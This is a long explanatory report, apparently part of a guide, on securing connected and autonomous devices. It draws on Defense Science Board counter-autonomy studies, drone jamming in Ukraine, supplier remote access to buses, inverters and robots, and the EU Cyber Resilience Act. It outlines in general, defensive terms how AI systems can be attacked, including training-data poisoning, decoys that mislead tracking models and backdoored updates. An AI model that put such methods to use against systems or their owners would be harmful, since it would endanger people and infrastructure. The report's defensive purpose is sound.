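A software update cannot repair a faulty glucose sensor or a corroded seal, so some faults need a recall. Unless the manufacturer knows which serial numbers came from which production line, it must recall every unit. The study of medical devices ended with 108 of its 182 recalls still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Until a recall is finished, the manufacturer can switch off the AI function remotely and leave the device on its fallback controller, if that controller does not rely on the faulty part. Offline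 units will miss that command, so owners should check their own inventory for the recalled serial numbers.

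## What military studies advise about autonomy and countermeasures

A manufacturer can remotely switch off a faulty AI function only while it has a link to the devices. In war, an enemy will try to cut that link, mislead the sensors and take over the software, so armed forces have long had to plan for attacks that most makers of household devices have never faced.

Much of the public advice on military autonomy and countermeasures comes from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary. *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary* (Armistead, 2020) describes the Board as nearly 50 retired military, government and industry leaders. The Board published studies of autonomy in 2012 and 2016, and in 2020 it released the summary of a study on how to defeat autonomous machines. These documents present expert judgements and almost no test results. The 2020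 panel also included members from Leidos and Raytheon, defence contractors with a commercial interest in what the Pentagon buys.

### From underused to urgent

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the US military was neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost connection. It attributed this to poor design, uncoordinated research and rushed deployment. Crews often learned to use a machine in combat, and many did not trust it to behave as intended. The military also had more data than people could review. According to the report's figures, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, each drone kept in the air around the clock needed 19 analysts, and up to 2,000 with new wide-area cameras.

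The Board also wanted the Pentagon to stop classifying machines by their level of autonomy. One machine performs several functions at once, some under close human control and some not, and the best division of work between human and machine changes during a mission. The same criticism applies to any such scale, including the four levels of authority described earlier. Those levels are useful when a designer assigns one to each command, as in the household with the boiler and the door lock, but misleading when a supplier quotes a single level for the whole product.

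The 2012 panel's other main criticism was that autonomous systems were brittle. A system that performs well in the conditions it was tuned for may fail abruptly in others, and the panel linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous weapons to deaths from friendly fire. Most of the military's experience had come from places where no enemy could challenge its aircraft, so the panel asked programme managers to consider jamming, cyber-attack and physical attack.

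Four years later, the Defense Science Board (2016) said autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted this was difficult to quantify. It urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, mainly because adversaries could buy the same commercial technology. Its advice on security and testing is more useful to people who build connected devices than its case for faster adoption.

The Board considered losing control of these machines a greater danger than theft of secrets. It traced many weaknesses to useful features. A machine that learns from experience can learn the wrong lesson if an enemy stages misleading events. Even a safety feature can help an attacker. If a drone returns to base whenever it loses contact, an enemy can send it back by jamming its signal.

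The Board accepted that nobody can test every input. It recommended running thousands of simulated scenarios, then testing the extreme cases in the real world to check that the simulation was accurate. The tests should include periods without communication and the conditions an enemy would create, and they should continue after release because software that learns keeps changing. A simulator can also run on the machine itself as a runtime monitor, trying out each incoming command before the machine obeys it. In a robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, operators used a simulator to predict what their robot was doing when the link was too poor for them to see it.

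#### An alarm for the Internet of Things

The 2016 study also proposed detecting attacks on connected devices from outside. Owners can rarely see inside a small device, so the Board wanted monitors that passively watch bulk network traffic for signs that many devices have been hijacked together. Internet providers already used similar methods to find large botnets. The study cited an estimate of more than 50 billion devices by 2020, which was far too high, but the proposal did not depend on that number.

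The plan was for DARPA to develop the monitors through five years of competitions, at an estimated cost of $80 million. Some teams would attack a test network of real and simulated devices while others tried to detect the attacks. Successful detection would earn ten times the prize for successful intrusion, because intrusion is easier. In each round, the attacks would become stealthier and the detecting teams would have fewer or poorer sensors.

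Such a monitor might have helped in the French refrigeration attacks if it had detected the same few servers contacting hundreds of controllers in one night. A forced defrost takes hours to ruin a shop's stock, so a warning within thirty minutes could have saved much of the food if somebody could reach the shop. The monitor would be much less useful for door locks or vehicles, where the harm follows the command within seconds. It would also be poor at detecting a harmful model that the manufacturer sends out, because the traffic would look like an ordinary update. A system that can identify a hijacked thermostat from its traffic may also reveal when the residents are out.

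For military vehicles, the Board proposed a separate set of competitions, costing $60 million over six years, to reward resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. One suggested design is a trusted module beside the main computer that stores clean copies of the essential software, checks whether the running copies have changed and restores them if they have. Like the freezer's separate limiter, the module can override the controller, but it can also repair it.

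### The 2020 study of counter-autonomy

The Defense Science Board (2020) asked how well the United States could defeat other countries' autonomous systems, then and 30 years later. It defined an autonomous system as a physical or digital system that can "act in accordance with delegated and bounded authority". In 2016 the Board had excluded machines that only follow fixed rules. The 2020 definition has no such exclusion and allows for machines in which only some functions are autonomous. Under it, a thermostat that may choose any temperature between 16°C and 21°C would arguably qualify.

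The panel chose a broad definition because "wherever autonomy is introduced, there is potential to attack it". An attacker may try to make a device do wrongly anything it is allowed to do without asking, so an approver needs to work out how someone could cause that for each permitted action.

The Board uses "counter-autonomy" to mean any method that makes an autonomous system fail in its mission or reduces its effectiveness. The table lists the methods named in the summary, with examples.

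| Method | Against a military drone | Against a connected device |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Shoot it down | Smash the camera |
| Confused sensors | Send false position signals | Aim a laser at the microphone |
| Poisoned data | Plant misleading images in its training data | Send doctored updates to a shared model |
| Cyber-attack | Take over the ground station | Log in with a hidden password |
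| Loss of the operator's trust | Cause false alarms until the crew stops using it | Cause false alarms until the owner switches it off |

The last method is easy to overlook because it leaves the device undamaged. A burglar could set off a camera's alarm on ten nights in a row and break in on the eleventh, after the owner has muted it. A high false alarm rate makes this attack easier, so it is a security weakness as well as a nuisance. Before reducing a camera's sensitivity, owners should check the recordings to see whether the same person or object keeps causing the alarms.

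The panel also discussed counter-counter-autonomy, but its use of the term is confusing. It counts protecting US systems as counter-autonomy, then uses counter-counter-autonomy for something that adversaries do to US weapons. The term makes most sense as the last step in a sequence. One side sends a drone, the other jams it, and the first side then enables the drone to fly without the radio link. The same people may have to work on all three steps.

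#### What the panel recommended

The panel struggled to find any US programme devoted to counter-autonomy, apart from the many aimed at small drones. It recommended putting one senior official in charge of counter-autonomy, separate from the official who leads work on autonomy but with equal authority, "to ensure independent thinking". It also wanted a Pentagon-wide community for autonomy and counter-autonomy, modelled on the existing stealth community, where some people work on hiding aircraft from radar and others on detecting them.

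The study recommended that the army, navy and air force create an opposing force, a unit that imitates the enemy's autonomous systems in exercises. It also recommended that they set up red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. It said officials who buy equipment should set and enforce guidelines on resistance to attacks specific to AI. Test officials should write guidance covering development, use in the field and maintenance, so that systems that passed their tests at purchase would be tested again later.

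The panel's remaining advice was to speed up security clearances for AI specialists, raise the limit on direct hiring from 5% to 10% of the workforce, and create a policy to ensure that imported autonomous systems are safe and secure. The public summary doesn't explain how to check an imported system.

The Board withheld its recommendations on intelligence from the public summary, which has only a heading and a note about sensitive content. Armistead says they are in the full report. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary which attacks the Board thought most likely or which countries it thought capable of them. The summary lists methods of attack without ranking them, a weakness it shares with the ITU's list of threats.

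### Jamming in Ukraine

Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. This figure reflects the importance of drones, but it is little evidence about autonomy because it includes drones that a person steers to the target by radio.

Jamming works best against a remotely piloted drone just before it hits. A jammer sends noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands, and radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the noise reaches the drone (10,000 / 500)² = 400 times as strongly as the commands. Defenders can put a jammer beside whatever they want to protect, so the pilot loses control on the final approach.

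One response was to move part of the guidance onto the drone. The pilot selects a target while the link still works, and a model on board then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone over the last stretch. In a widely quoted 2025 estimate, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, it cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from about seven to about 1.3.

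This is some of the best evidence that onboard AI can make a machine less vulnerable to attack, but it does not come from a controlled trial, and units with the newer drones may also have had better pilots or easier targets. Both sides also counter jamming without AI by flying drones that the pilot controls through a thin optical cable trailing behind.

Onboard guidance also gives defenders a new target, the drone's tracking model. Jamming a link that the drone no longer needs will not stop it, but smoke, decoys and camouflage may mislead the model. The printed umbrellas that drew camera drones towards them exploited this general kind of tracking. Designers of civilian devices face the same trade-off when they move a function from the cloud to the device. The function will keep working during an outage, but an attacker who buys the device can study its model at leisure.

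### What the Pentagon did with the advice

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It aimed to prevent unintended attacks and listed poor communications and enemy cyber-attacks among the possible causes. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

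Under that version, officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary may waive either review for urgent military need, and laboratory work needs neither, according to Breaking Defense (2023). According to a letter from the US senator Ruben Gallego to the defence secretary, the procedures must ensure that weapons function as intended, operate in limited areas, allow people to terminate an engagement and are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation" (Gallego (2026)). The last requirement is close to what the Board asked for in 2020. But the directive covers only weapons, so a warehouse robot or security camera on a military base does not go through these reviews.

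The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version seems to be public. Gallego feared that a rushed rewrite would shorten testing, and pointed out that an enemy might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get an allied country to close its bases to US forces. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, asks for an update to the directive's definitions instead of a rewrite. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

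#### Research and testing

DARPA has funded research that fits the Board's advice. Its GARD programme developed defences against adversarial inputs and tools for testing them, and its later SABER programme is meant to build a red team that attacks AI in realistic battlefield conditions. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urged the Air Force to name a senior official responsible for testing AI.

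The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to the office that oversees realistic weapons tests across the armed forces, on the grounds that parts of it were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). According to DefenseScoop, the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order, which limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military staff. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80%.

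The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon programmes. The report gives no single figure for the reduction, but as a rough measure, the number of programmes per employee rose from about 1.8 to 3.8, counting administrative staff. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accept that the cuts could speed up deliveries, but fear the loss of independent oversight.

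KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a separate GAO report from October 2026, which includes a survey of 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

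#### Policy in 2026

The Pentagon has now given autonomy a powerful leader, but the Board also wanted one of equal rank for counter-autonomy. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding most unmanned systems. A joint task force deals with enemy drones, the one area of counter-autonomy that the Board found in 2020 was not being neglected. There seems to be no public sign of an equally senior official for counter-autonomy as a whole, though some of that work may be secret.

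In September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for the plan. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know the equipment well but would answer to the people who want to field it.

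Commanders may also give AI more authority. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine approved in April foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used earlier for connected devices, AI would go from advising to acting with a human veto. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

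Approvals for counter-drone equipment are also getting faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memo that requires officials to reuse existing test results when commanders face the same threat. It also bars them from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids wasted work, but the definition of a material change matters, because a detector tested in a desert may work worse in snow even if the equipment hasn't changed.

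The Board asked for faster adoption and for testing throughout a system's life. The public record suggests that the Pentagon has put far more effort into speeding adoption than into this testing.

### What civilian buyers and manufacturers can use

#### Red teams that can delay a release

The Board's call for red teams applies well to civilian devices, as does its reason for giving counter-autonomy a separate leader. A manufacturer's engineers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the product. A red team should report to someone other than the product manager, and that person must be able to delay the release. A small company can hire outsiders for a few weeks before each major version.

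A buyer who receives a red team's report should ask who chose the targets, how long the team had, and whether it tested the final hardware running the compressed model that ships. If a team had only two days with a locked device and found nothing, that is weak evidence that the device is secure. The red team should imitate the product's likely attackers, such as a burglar, a former employee or a criminal running a script against thousands of devices, because few manufacturers of products like lamps need protection against a military.

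#### Tests with a bad connection

Unplugging the router, as recommended earlier, shows what a device does without a network. Military studies also consider the harder cases of a link that only partly works or that an enemy controls. The tests below use ordinary laboratory equipment. Testers should work in a shielded room or simulate the interference in software, because private use of radio jammers is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

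| What the tester does | What the device should do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the link halfway through a command | Finish safely or return to the previous state | A valve stays half open |
| Delays every message by thirty seconds | Reject commands that are too old | A robot obeys a "go" after someone has stepped in front of it |
| Drops half the messages at random | Switch to the fallback and stay there until the link is steady | The device keeps alternating between the AI and the fallback |
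| Blocks the link for an hour, then restores it | Reconnect and report the gap | The device carries out an hour of stored commands at once |
| Supplies a false position | Compare it with wheel or motion sensors | A delivery robot drives to the wrong address |

The tester should also consider who benefits when the fallback starts. Suppose an office door unlocks whenever it loses its connection, so that a network failure cannot trap anyone inside. A burglar with a jammer can then open it from the street. The door should instead stay locked from outside and always open by hand from inside. The same question applies to a security camera that stops recording, or an alarm that goes quiet, when it loses contact with its server.

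#### Advice that does not fit civilian life

The military case for speed applies poorly to consumer devices. The Pentagon reasonably counts delay as a risk because a commander who waits for a better drone defence may lose soldiers, but a household that waits six months for a smarter oven loses very little. Delay matters more for a security patch that fixes a flaw attackers are already using, or a medical monitor that detects something older models miss. In those cases the supplier should be able to identify the people whom delay would harm.

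Combat is also a poor model for how manufacturers should test devices. An army can send a hundred cheap drones, lose half and learn from the losses, and its soldiers have training and a chain of command. A manufacturer that learns from failures in the same way is experimenting on customers, who may not know they are taking part. Staged updates are the closest civilian equivalent, and they are acceptable only when limits on what the device can do keep each failure minor.

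Military resilience means carrying on with the mission during an attack. For a civilian robot arm or delivery vehicle, it is usually better to stop. Freezers, winter heating and medical monitors are closer to the military case because stopping them does harm. Their basic function must continue while the rest of the device is compromised, so the Board's idea of a separate module with clean copies suits them better than it suits a robot.

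Secrecy is the military advice that least suits commercial IoT devices. The Board wanted the Pentagon to keep test data out of enemy hands, and an armed force can do this and still order its units to install a fix. The manufacturer of a shop's refrigeration controller cannot order the shop to install one. Its customers will update or disconnect the controller only if somebody tells them plainly what an attacker could do.

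## Judging suppliers and their remote access

In 2020 the Defense Science Board asked for a policy to ensure that imported autonomous systems are safe, but it did not publish a way to check them. Bus companies and solar developers now also need a way to check imported systems. The maker of a connected device can usually change how it behaves by sending an update, and the owner's firewall lets the update through because the owner wants security patches. A dishonest employee, a government that can give the maker orders, or an intruder who gets into the maker's update server could misuse this access. In each case the device would accept the update because its signature would be genuine.

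### What a buyer can check

| Question | How to check | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign an update? | Ask the maker to name every company that holds a key or delivers files | Whether anyone would misuse the key |
| Where does the data go? | Record the device's traffic for a few weeks, including an update and a fault | What encrypted messages contain, or who can log in to the server |
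| Does it work offline? | Block every connection, including any built-in SIM card | Whether the maker planted a command before delivery that acts on a later date |
| Can the owner hold updates? | Install one on a test unit first | A backdoor whose trigger the testers do not know |

A company the buyer has never dealt with may have access to its devices. Experts who examined buses for Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, found weaknesses in an update platform that the Chinese bus maker Yutong shares with the platform provider's other customers, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The provider has since fixed them. A large operator can ask for devices that accept only updates signed by both the maker and the operator, so that neither can change the fleet alone. The operator then has to guard its signing key carefully, because losing it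 would also block security patches.

Traffic volume gives some indication of what a device is sending, even when the content is encrypted. A device that sends a few kilobytes every five minutes is not streaming video. The location of the server it connects to is less informative, because staff in another country may be able to log in to that server.

A device with its own SIM card can stay online when the router is unplugged, so the earlier outage test does not show how it works offline. The buyer has to remove the card or test the device somewhere without mobile coverage, and should ask whether disconnecting it affects the warranty.

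Holding an update gives engineers time to see what it changes. This works fairly well for ordinary software, but with a new AI model they can only compare its behaviour with the old model's. Testing most updates on one unit for a few days is reasonable, though urgent security patches should go faster, as they should in staged updates.

### RAND's warning about robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They fear that an enemy could use artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to take over machines that people have already bought. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles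 block the highways.

The paper gives no probability for such an attack. Its count of robots combines driverless vehicles, drones and mobile robots from many makers, but a malicious update reaches only the devices that accept one maker's signature. The size of the largest fleet on a single update channel is therefore a better measure of this risk. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a flaw shared by many makers could affect more devices.

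One proposal arranges the protections as a pyramid. Safe design is the base, so that a robot that breaks down moves somewhere it can wait for collection. Physical and digital security form the middle layer. Law is at the top and includes liability, mandatory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities, such as civilian robots that carry weapons.

One of their sample policies would let robots receive software only while stationary, through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would keep a hijacker from using a moving robot's update channel, but the station would still deliver a bad update if the maker had signed it. Another would require robots to have wireless receivers that can shut them down. This would help the police stop a hijacked robot, but a burglar who could imitate the signal could also stop a security robot.

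Their advice to include only the hardware and software a task needs is easier to apply, because a buyer can follow it without waiting for a law. A floor-cleaning robot doesn't need an arm, and it probably doesn't need a microphone, or a processor large enough to run a general-purpose model.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions, if any, lack an economic cost. The strength and dexterity that let a robot lift a patient would also let an attacker use it to hurt one. Bans would be hard to verify across so many machines, and a maker could meet a ban's wording while evading its purpose. The researchers therefore prefer restrictions that depend on the setting, so that a cleaning robot could work in an ordinary office but not in a military command centre.

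RAND's 2024 assessment, part of a series for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers the risks that AI-enabled critical infrastructure will face over ten years. It draws on literature about smart cities, where a few suppliers may each have remote access to systems such as lighting or traffic control. Both RAND studies are desk research, so they can help a buyer list what might go wrong but not decide whether a particular product is dangerous.

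### What investigators found and what they inferred

#### Yutong's electric buses

In autumn 2025 Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. The new Yutong bus could receive updates through a Romanian SIM card, and this connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The buses' cameras had no internet connection. Ruter inferred that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus, but did not report that anyone had done so. *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut* (Thubron, 2025) reproduces a social media post claiming that Yutong could detonate its buses. That claim goes far beyond Ruter's published findings.

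The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive updates over the air. But it was three years old, so the test could not separate the effects of age and origin. Ruter has since stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*.

Yutong says remote control of its buses is technically impossible. It told Sustainable Bus, in *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. According to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*, Britain's NCSC concluded that a remote shutdown was technically possible but found no evidence that one had occurred, and the government plans no ban. Yutong may be accurately describing how it uses the connection, but an approver should judge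 the risk by what the connection allows.

The remedy was fairly simple because the bus had only one link to the outside. Ruter can isolate the bus and delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. Singapore's transport authority says its existing Yutong buses do not support over-the-air updates, so buses can evidently operate without them.

Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses, which disables remote diagnostics and may affect warranty repairs, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja*. Roughly a quarter of the Helsinki region's buses are Yutongs, and the authorities reportedly intend to use the region's buses to evacuate people in an emergency.

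#### Solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that US experts who dismantle grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. One source said some Chinese batteries also contained undocumented cellular radios.

Reuters' report of hidden devices in Chinese-made inverters relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries, and pv magazine could not verify them (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). The Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious. For instance, a manufacturer might have bought a standard circuit board with a radio it never meant to use.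 The public therefore has no physical evidence of the devices and does not know their purpose.

Inverters have documented remote access for maintenance, so they could put the grid at risk even without hidden radios. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could widely disrupt Europe's electricity supplies. A European manufacturers' association estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity there, so an attacker would need to control at most 2% of it. The association's members would gain from restrictions on Chinese inverters, and solar panels produce nothing at night, but even a tenth of the estimated capacity would be well above 4 gigawatts.

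#### Unitree's robots

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of several models from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots. The robots had the same built-in keys. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the published demonstration only restarted a robot, and that the researchers inferred an infected robot could infect others nearby. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that in August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, who had found new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, tested such an attack, but only between two robots in the same room.

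Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July 2025, two months after they first contacted it. It treated Laflamme better and repaired a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months. However, SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that no corrected firmware had been publicly confirmed when Laflamme published.

The evidence on spying is weaker. The abstract of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) states that Unitree's G1 robot sent audio and visual data to outside servers without the user's consent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter paper from the same month, says its limited inspection could not confirm this. In ten minutes of recording, the inspection captured a report every five minutes on the battery, joints, orientation and running software.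 According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree says its robots are offline by default and send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region.

The shorter paper also gives a data rate of about 1 megabit per second for the main connection. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes needs only about 0.12 kilobits per second, less than one eight-thousandth of that. The higher figure may describe a short burst, or the robot may have been sending something else, but the researchers do not explain the difference. An owner could settle the question by measuring the traffic for a week. Until then, the proven danger is a stranger within Bluetooth range. Mayoral-Vilches advises turning Bluetooth off and putting the robot on an isolated network, which reduces both that danger and any risk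 from the unexplained traffic.

### Restricting countries or binding every maker

Governments have started to restrict connected devices according to where they come from.

| Measure | What triggers it | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule, as adopted in January 2025 | Links to China or Russia in a car's connectivity or automated-driving systems | Import and sale of passenger cars, from model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware | Heavier vehicles such as city buses |
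| Additions to the US Covered List, July 2026 | Production outside the United States | New models of mobile robots and connected inverters | Models approved earlier, and federal purchases |
| EU funding ban, April 2026 | Inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | EU money for energy projects | Projects without EU money |

The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), maintains the Covered List and adds products to it when security agencies judge them an unacceptable risk. New models on the list cannot get the approval that most electronic devices need before sale, though makers can apply for an exemption. The list's definition of a mobile robot also includes robot vacuums, lawn mowers and delivery robots, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026). In August the FCC limited the inverter entry to models that connect to the utility grid and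 can communicate, because a fault in an off-grid system stays local.

The EU's approach is less settled. Its revised Cybersecurity Act, proposed in 2026, would identify high-risk suppliers and exclude them from the European grid, according to PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026). By September, a draft on inverters suggested targeting individual suppliers instead of countries, as *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry complained that the EU had acted "without any factual evidence".

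#### The case for restrictions by country

A maker can replace a device's software after an inspection, so the buyer has to trust the maker's future conduct. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so even an honest maker might have to send a harmful update. Christoph Podewils, who represents European solar manufacturers, argues in Antena 3's *China ar putea controla rețeaua electrică europeană* that buyers of Chinese inverters must trust the Chinese government as well as the company. Podewils has a commercial interest, but his argument holds regardless.

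Disconnecting a device does not fully remove the risk from its maker, which could have planted a command before delivery. Officials can also check where a device was made much more easily than they can examine every update for a million devices.

#### The case for the same rules for everyone

The refrigeration controllers that intruders attacked in 2026 were Danish and American brands, so a ban on Chinese equipment would not have protected any of the shops. A rule against hidden passwords and exposed control panels would have applied to both makers. In December 2026, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I.) described flaws that let strangers control other people's Shark robot vacuums, also an American brand.

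The broadest comparison of suppliers supports this side. Movia, which runs bus services in the Copenhagen region, had the auditing firm EY assess electric buses from three Chinese makers and several European ones. EY found no reason to regard Chinese buses as generally less secure, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY recommended that contracts require makers to disclose remote access, report incidents quickly and let operators disable functions, for example by removing the SIM card. But an audit of a maker's security practices does not show whether the maker would obey a hostile order, so it does not answer the other side's main argument.

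Restricting devices by country of origin also has side effects. EU-funded projects face delays of six to twelve months while developers wait for European inverters, Antena 3 reports. Developers are turning to suppliers that include German and Austrian companies, but new models made in those countries would need an exemption to enter the US market. Under the FCC's usual rules, makers of listed devices could not change the software on models the FCC had already approved. The FCC therefore issued a waiver until 1 January 2029 for updates that protect consumers, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). If the waiver is not extended, a rule meant to improve security could leave older robots and inverters without patches.

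#### Choosing between them

Common standards reduce carelessness and break-ins, which have already ruined food in hundreds of shops. Restrictions by origin guard against a government giving orders to a maker, and the evidence for that danger mostly concerns what the maker's access would permit. The lack of a known attack does not offer much reassurance, since a government would probably save such access for a crisis. General product law, covered in the next section, can require good security from a maker but cannot free it from its own government's orders.

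Restrictions by origin are therefore easiest to justify where one order could do severe damage and the owner cannot practically isolate the device. A bus company can put a firewall in each vehicle and limit any one maker's share of the fleet, so that it can still run a service if it loses every bus from that maker. Grid inverters are harder to protect. If control of 3 to 4 gigawatts is enough to disrupt supplies, a limit on each maker's share would have to be very low to help, and many inverters are in homes where nobody manages a firewall.

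## Meeting rules that differ from sector to sector

Restrictions by country of origin affect only certain products, but every connected device must meet the ordinary law for its type. The same camera and AI model can face four different sets of rules, depending on whether they go into a doorbell, a hospital monitor, a car or a military gate.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The broadest law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It applies to almost any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network and is sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. It also covers the manufacturer's own cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions. The Act would therefore cover a server like the one that let strangers reach other people's Romo vacuums, as well as the vacuum itself.

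From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. A hidden password calculated from the date, like the one in the Danfoss controller, would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Essential functions must stay available even after an incident, which gives manufacturers a legal reason to build a fallback controller. Where possible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features, so that an owner can install patches straight away and still test a new AI model before accepting it.

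The manufacturer must handle security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. This appears to mean that a refrigeration controller that shops use for fifteen years should get about fifteen years of support. However, manufacturers may also consider how long competitors support similar products, which could shorten the period. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. The duty covers only security flaws, so it does not oblige a manufacturer to retrain a model that distribution shift has made less accurate.

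Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers may assess their own products. However, an independent body must check products listed as "important", such as smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors, talking toys and home assistants, unless the manufacturer has followed official EU standards in full.

The Act exempts medical devices, cars and other vehicles covered by EU vehicle approval, certified aviation products and marine equipment. It also exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, so an ordinary camera that a military base buys from a catalogue is still covered.

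The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties do not apply to units sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone later makes a substantial modification, one that affects their security compliance or changes their intended purpose. Retraining a model to detect people more accurately probably does not count, but adding face recognition to a people counter probably does. In July 2026 the European Commission announced non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

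#### Reporting attacks

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
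| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report on a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national incident response team receives it and passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the reporting period starts once the manufacturer has made a prompt initial assessment and is reasonably certain that an event has happened.

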